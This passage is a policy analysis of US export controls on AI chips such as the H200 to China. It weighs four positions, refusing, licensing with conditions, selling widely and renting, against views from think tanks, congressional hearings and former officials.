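Participants in the debate over chip sales to China disagree about the value of almost every symbol in the model, partly because they have different ideas of the harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), a Washington think tank, agrees that the government should stop American companies from selling advanced AI technology to the Chinese military, but calls cutting those companies off from the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". On this view, only military and similar uses count as misuse, so *p* is well below 1 and inspectors have specific uses to look for.

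At the Council on Foreign Relations press briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* on 9 December 2025, the China specialist Rush Doshi argued that keeping chips out of Chinese missile systems was only part of the purpose of the controls. He said the larger question was which country would lead in robotics, manufacturing and the next round of technology. If he is right, a Chinese car maker contributes to the harm even when it uses its H200s exactly as the licence allows. Then *p* is 1, an inspector has no violation to find, and a trigger based on misuse is useless however quickly it works. Only refusing the licence or capping the number of chips would help.

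Four main positions follow from different answers to these questions.

| Position | Likelihood of misuse | Value of the sale | Detection | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse by default | High | Small for the country as a whole | Too slow to help | Close to zero |
| License with conditions | Low for screened buyers | Worth having in limited volumes | Certifications and checks | Little discussed |
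| Sell widely | Low, or of little consequence | Very large | Secondary | Dependence on future supply |
| Rent instead of selling | Not the main dispute | At least as large as from selling | Easier for the provider | High |

### Refusing by default

*The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire's response to the January 2026 rule, recommends exporting no AI chips to China. He estimates that a million H200s would raise the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 per cent over what Chinese chips alone would provide. The most likely buyers include companies with documented ties to the Chinese armed forces and security services. Commerce could rarely prove that an exporter's certification was knowingly false. He thus puts *p* and *h* high and *λ* close to zero.

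Former officials from both parties made similar arguments at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in January 2026. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Testimony published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) quoted Lin Junyang, an Alibaba scientist, who saw at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years because of China's shortage of computing power.

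The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, prefers a partial version. His AI Overwatch Act, which the committee approved that month, would require officials to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than the H200 and give Congress 30 days to review, and possibly block, licences for other advanced chips, according to Tech Policy Press. The bill is modelled on the rules for arms sales. It would leave officials no discretion over the most powerful chips and add a second prior assessment, by elected representatives, for the rest.

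The most serious objection is that refused buyers will get computing power elsewhere. In the model, refusal also has a net reach, which may be well below 1. Some of the best evidence for this comes from David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports strict controls. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) cites an independent estimate that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

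Refusing licences still serves a purpose despite smuggling on that scale. BIS approved 879,868 chips in about six months, a third more than the median estimate for all chips smuggled up to 2025, and licensed buyers can order openly, with a warranty.

Feith also disputes the claim that refusing to sell chips to China drives it to make its own. Huawei will probably produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million in the United States. He attributes China's self-reliance to its own industrial policy, since it also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. These examples show that China pursues self-reliance even when it isn't refused chips, but refusal could still speed it up. Michael Horowitz, who also spoke at the Council's briefing and opposed the H200 sales, accepted that export controls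 cause substitution and "generally buy you time". The case for refusal therefore depends on how valuable that time is.

### Licensing with conditions

BIS reasons in the January 2026 rule that the sales will help secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, provided that conditions protect national security. It says the conditions will make the exports more transparent and are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply. BIS thus relies on screening to lower *p* and a volume cap to limit *h*. *U.S. chip policy on China* (Moretti, 2026) reports that Nvidia praised the policy as "a thoughtful balance that is great for America". Mast called the know-your-customer requirements "significant" at the January hearing, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. However, he attacked the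 approvals that followed.

Critics mainly doubt that the US could detect violations or enforce the conditions in China. Jon Finer, who was deputy national security adviser under President Biden, objected at the same hearing that the rule would give Commerce a lot more work and rely on Chinese buyers. IAPS doubts that BIS could detect a transfer of model weights over a Chinese network. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, adds that Chinese law requires companies to assist military and security organisations. Alibaba might therefore have no lawful way to keep its promise.

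A defender of the policy can concede all this and still rely on the cap, which works without inspection. CNAS estimates that American computing power has grown about threefold a year. If that continued and the amount exported stayed fixed, after two years the exports would be a ninth as large relative to American computing power. CNAS grants that this would reduce the harm to national security, though not remove it. McGuire similarly conceded at the briefing that a single H200 does not matter, and said the danger comes from accumulating many of them.

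The strength of this reply depends on whether the cap holds. BIS can change it at any time, and McGuire calculates that applying the same 50 per cent formula to newer chips could let 2.5 million GB300s go to China in the following year. The approvals also suggest that the case-by-case review may have decided which companies received chips, while the cap decided how many. In January CNAS estimated the cap for the H200 and MI325X together at about 890,000 H200-equivalents, and by May BIS had approved almost that many chips. The closeness may be a coincidence, since the cap figure is an estimate and BIS also seems to have limited how many chips each buyer could get.

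AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a stricter version, in which the United States would match the quality of exported chips to the best that China makes itself and also cap their quantity. Each chip would then do little harm, because the buyer could have bought a similar one from Huawei. McGuire forecasts that China will not field a chip as capable as the H200 until 2028. If that is right, the H200 would have failed this test in 2026. The cap would still be necessary because China's chip supply falls short in quantity as well as quality.

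### Selling widely

Eastland and Ford report that Nvidia and AMD argue that selling AI hardware to China helps American national security. David Sacks has been the best-known advocate of wide sales inside the government, and he opposed the AI Overwatch Act, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. Adam Segal, who chaired the Council's briefing, summarised Sacks's argument as "flood the zone", meaning to get as many people as possible to adopt American technology. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* calls it naive to think that keeping sales very low will cement American leadership.

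Supporters of this position mainly dispute the value of the sale. They count the spread of American technology and the money for research as benefits to the whole country. They also argue that sales create leverage, since a China that depends on American chips would have something to lose if the supply stopped.

Just Security, an online law and policy journal, disputes the idea of dependence by comparing a chip to a generator rather than an electricity company, because the maker can't control how the chip is used once it is running, and the owner can later replace it. McGuire agreed at the briefing that American technology should dominate world markets, but said this should mean American chips in American clouds running American models. He said that selling chips to Alibaba to run Chinese models would strengthen a competitor. Horowitz added that trying to drive out Chinese producers by flooding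 their market had failed in every other kind of product for 20 to 30 years.

Supporters can reply that AI chips are harder to replace than generators because programmers write their software for a particular maker's chips. Beijing's efforts to discourage Chinese companies from buying H200s give this argument some support, since they suggest that Beijing takes the danger of dependence seriously. But they also suggest that it will intervene before the dependence becomes strong enough to be useful.

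The commercial benefit is also disputed. Doshi argued that the same Taiwanese factories make chips for American customers, so each chip made for China may mean one fewer for the United States, and Nvidia would have earned the money anyway. His argument holds only while chips are scarce. IAPS estimates that the government's share would raise at most $6.75 billion, about 0.13 per cent of annual federal tax revenue.

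Horowitz offered a better argument for selling, although he did not accept it. If competition in AI lasts for a generation, no single chip is decisive, and the government might as well let companies export. On this argument, *h* is small for any one sale. McGuire mentioned that AI might also turn out to be much less important than people think, but noted that the administration's other policies are based on the opposite assumption.

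Wide sales can also make officials less willing to suspend licences. The chief executives of Nvidia, Micron, Apple and Tesla travelled to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, and Lawfare (2026) describes them as lobbying at his side to sell to China. The more such companies sell, the more they stand to lose from a suspension, and the longer officials may hesitate to impose one. A policy of selling widely and suspending later therefore tends to lower the rate of suspension it relies on.

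### Renting instead of selling

The proposal to rent is a response to the limited reach of a chip suspension. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues that selling H20s for a share of the revenue gives up leverage, and that renting computing power would keep the American advantage in chips permanently. At the Council's briefing, Jessica Brandt argued for renting because a provider can cut off access at any stage, customers have more difficulty redirecting rented computing power undetected, and each renewal is a chance to negotiate. She added that American cloud companies would earn money alongside the chipmakers, but doubted that either renting or selling would stop China from developing its own chips.

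The strongest objection, from Feith's testimony, is that when a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia or Virginia, the hardware stays outside China but most of the strategic benefit goes there. A high reach does not help once a customer has trained a model and copied it. If the harm is China's total computing power, as Doshi believes, a rented H200 adds as much to it as a sold one, at least until someone switches it off.

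Advocates of renting can answer the first part of this by limiting what a customer can do before anyone checks. Suppose a provider reviews its large customers every 30 days, and each review has an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a forbidden training run. Three reviews take place within 100 days, so the provider would stop seven runs in eight before they finished. The provider can also limit the size of the cluster, as the threshold of 12 million TPP does, which slows each run and leaves time for more reviews. These measures are harder to apply to chips that are sold and kept elsewhere.

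They do not answer the second part. Someone who objects to any growth in China's computing power should want to limit rentals as well as sales. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, gave some support to the view that rented capacity matters. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, he warned investors that the November 2026 restrictions would set back companies across China and could slow their next models in the short term. He was discussing rules on chip manufacturing as well as remote access, so his remark does not show how much of the harm would come from each.

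Renting also requires a provider that will act when the authority asks, and a foreign provider with enough chips might not. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks controls on cloud computing will depend on how broadly the government defines them and whether it can enforce them technically. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how customers accumulate and use computing power over time. An authority that chose renting would need fewer export officers and many more staff who can interpret cloud providers' billing records.
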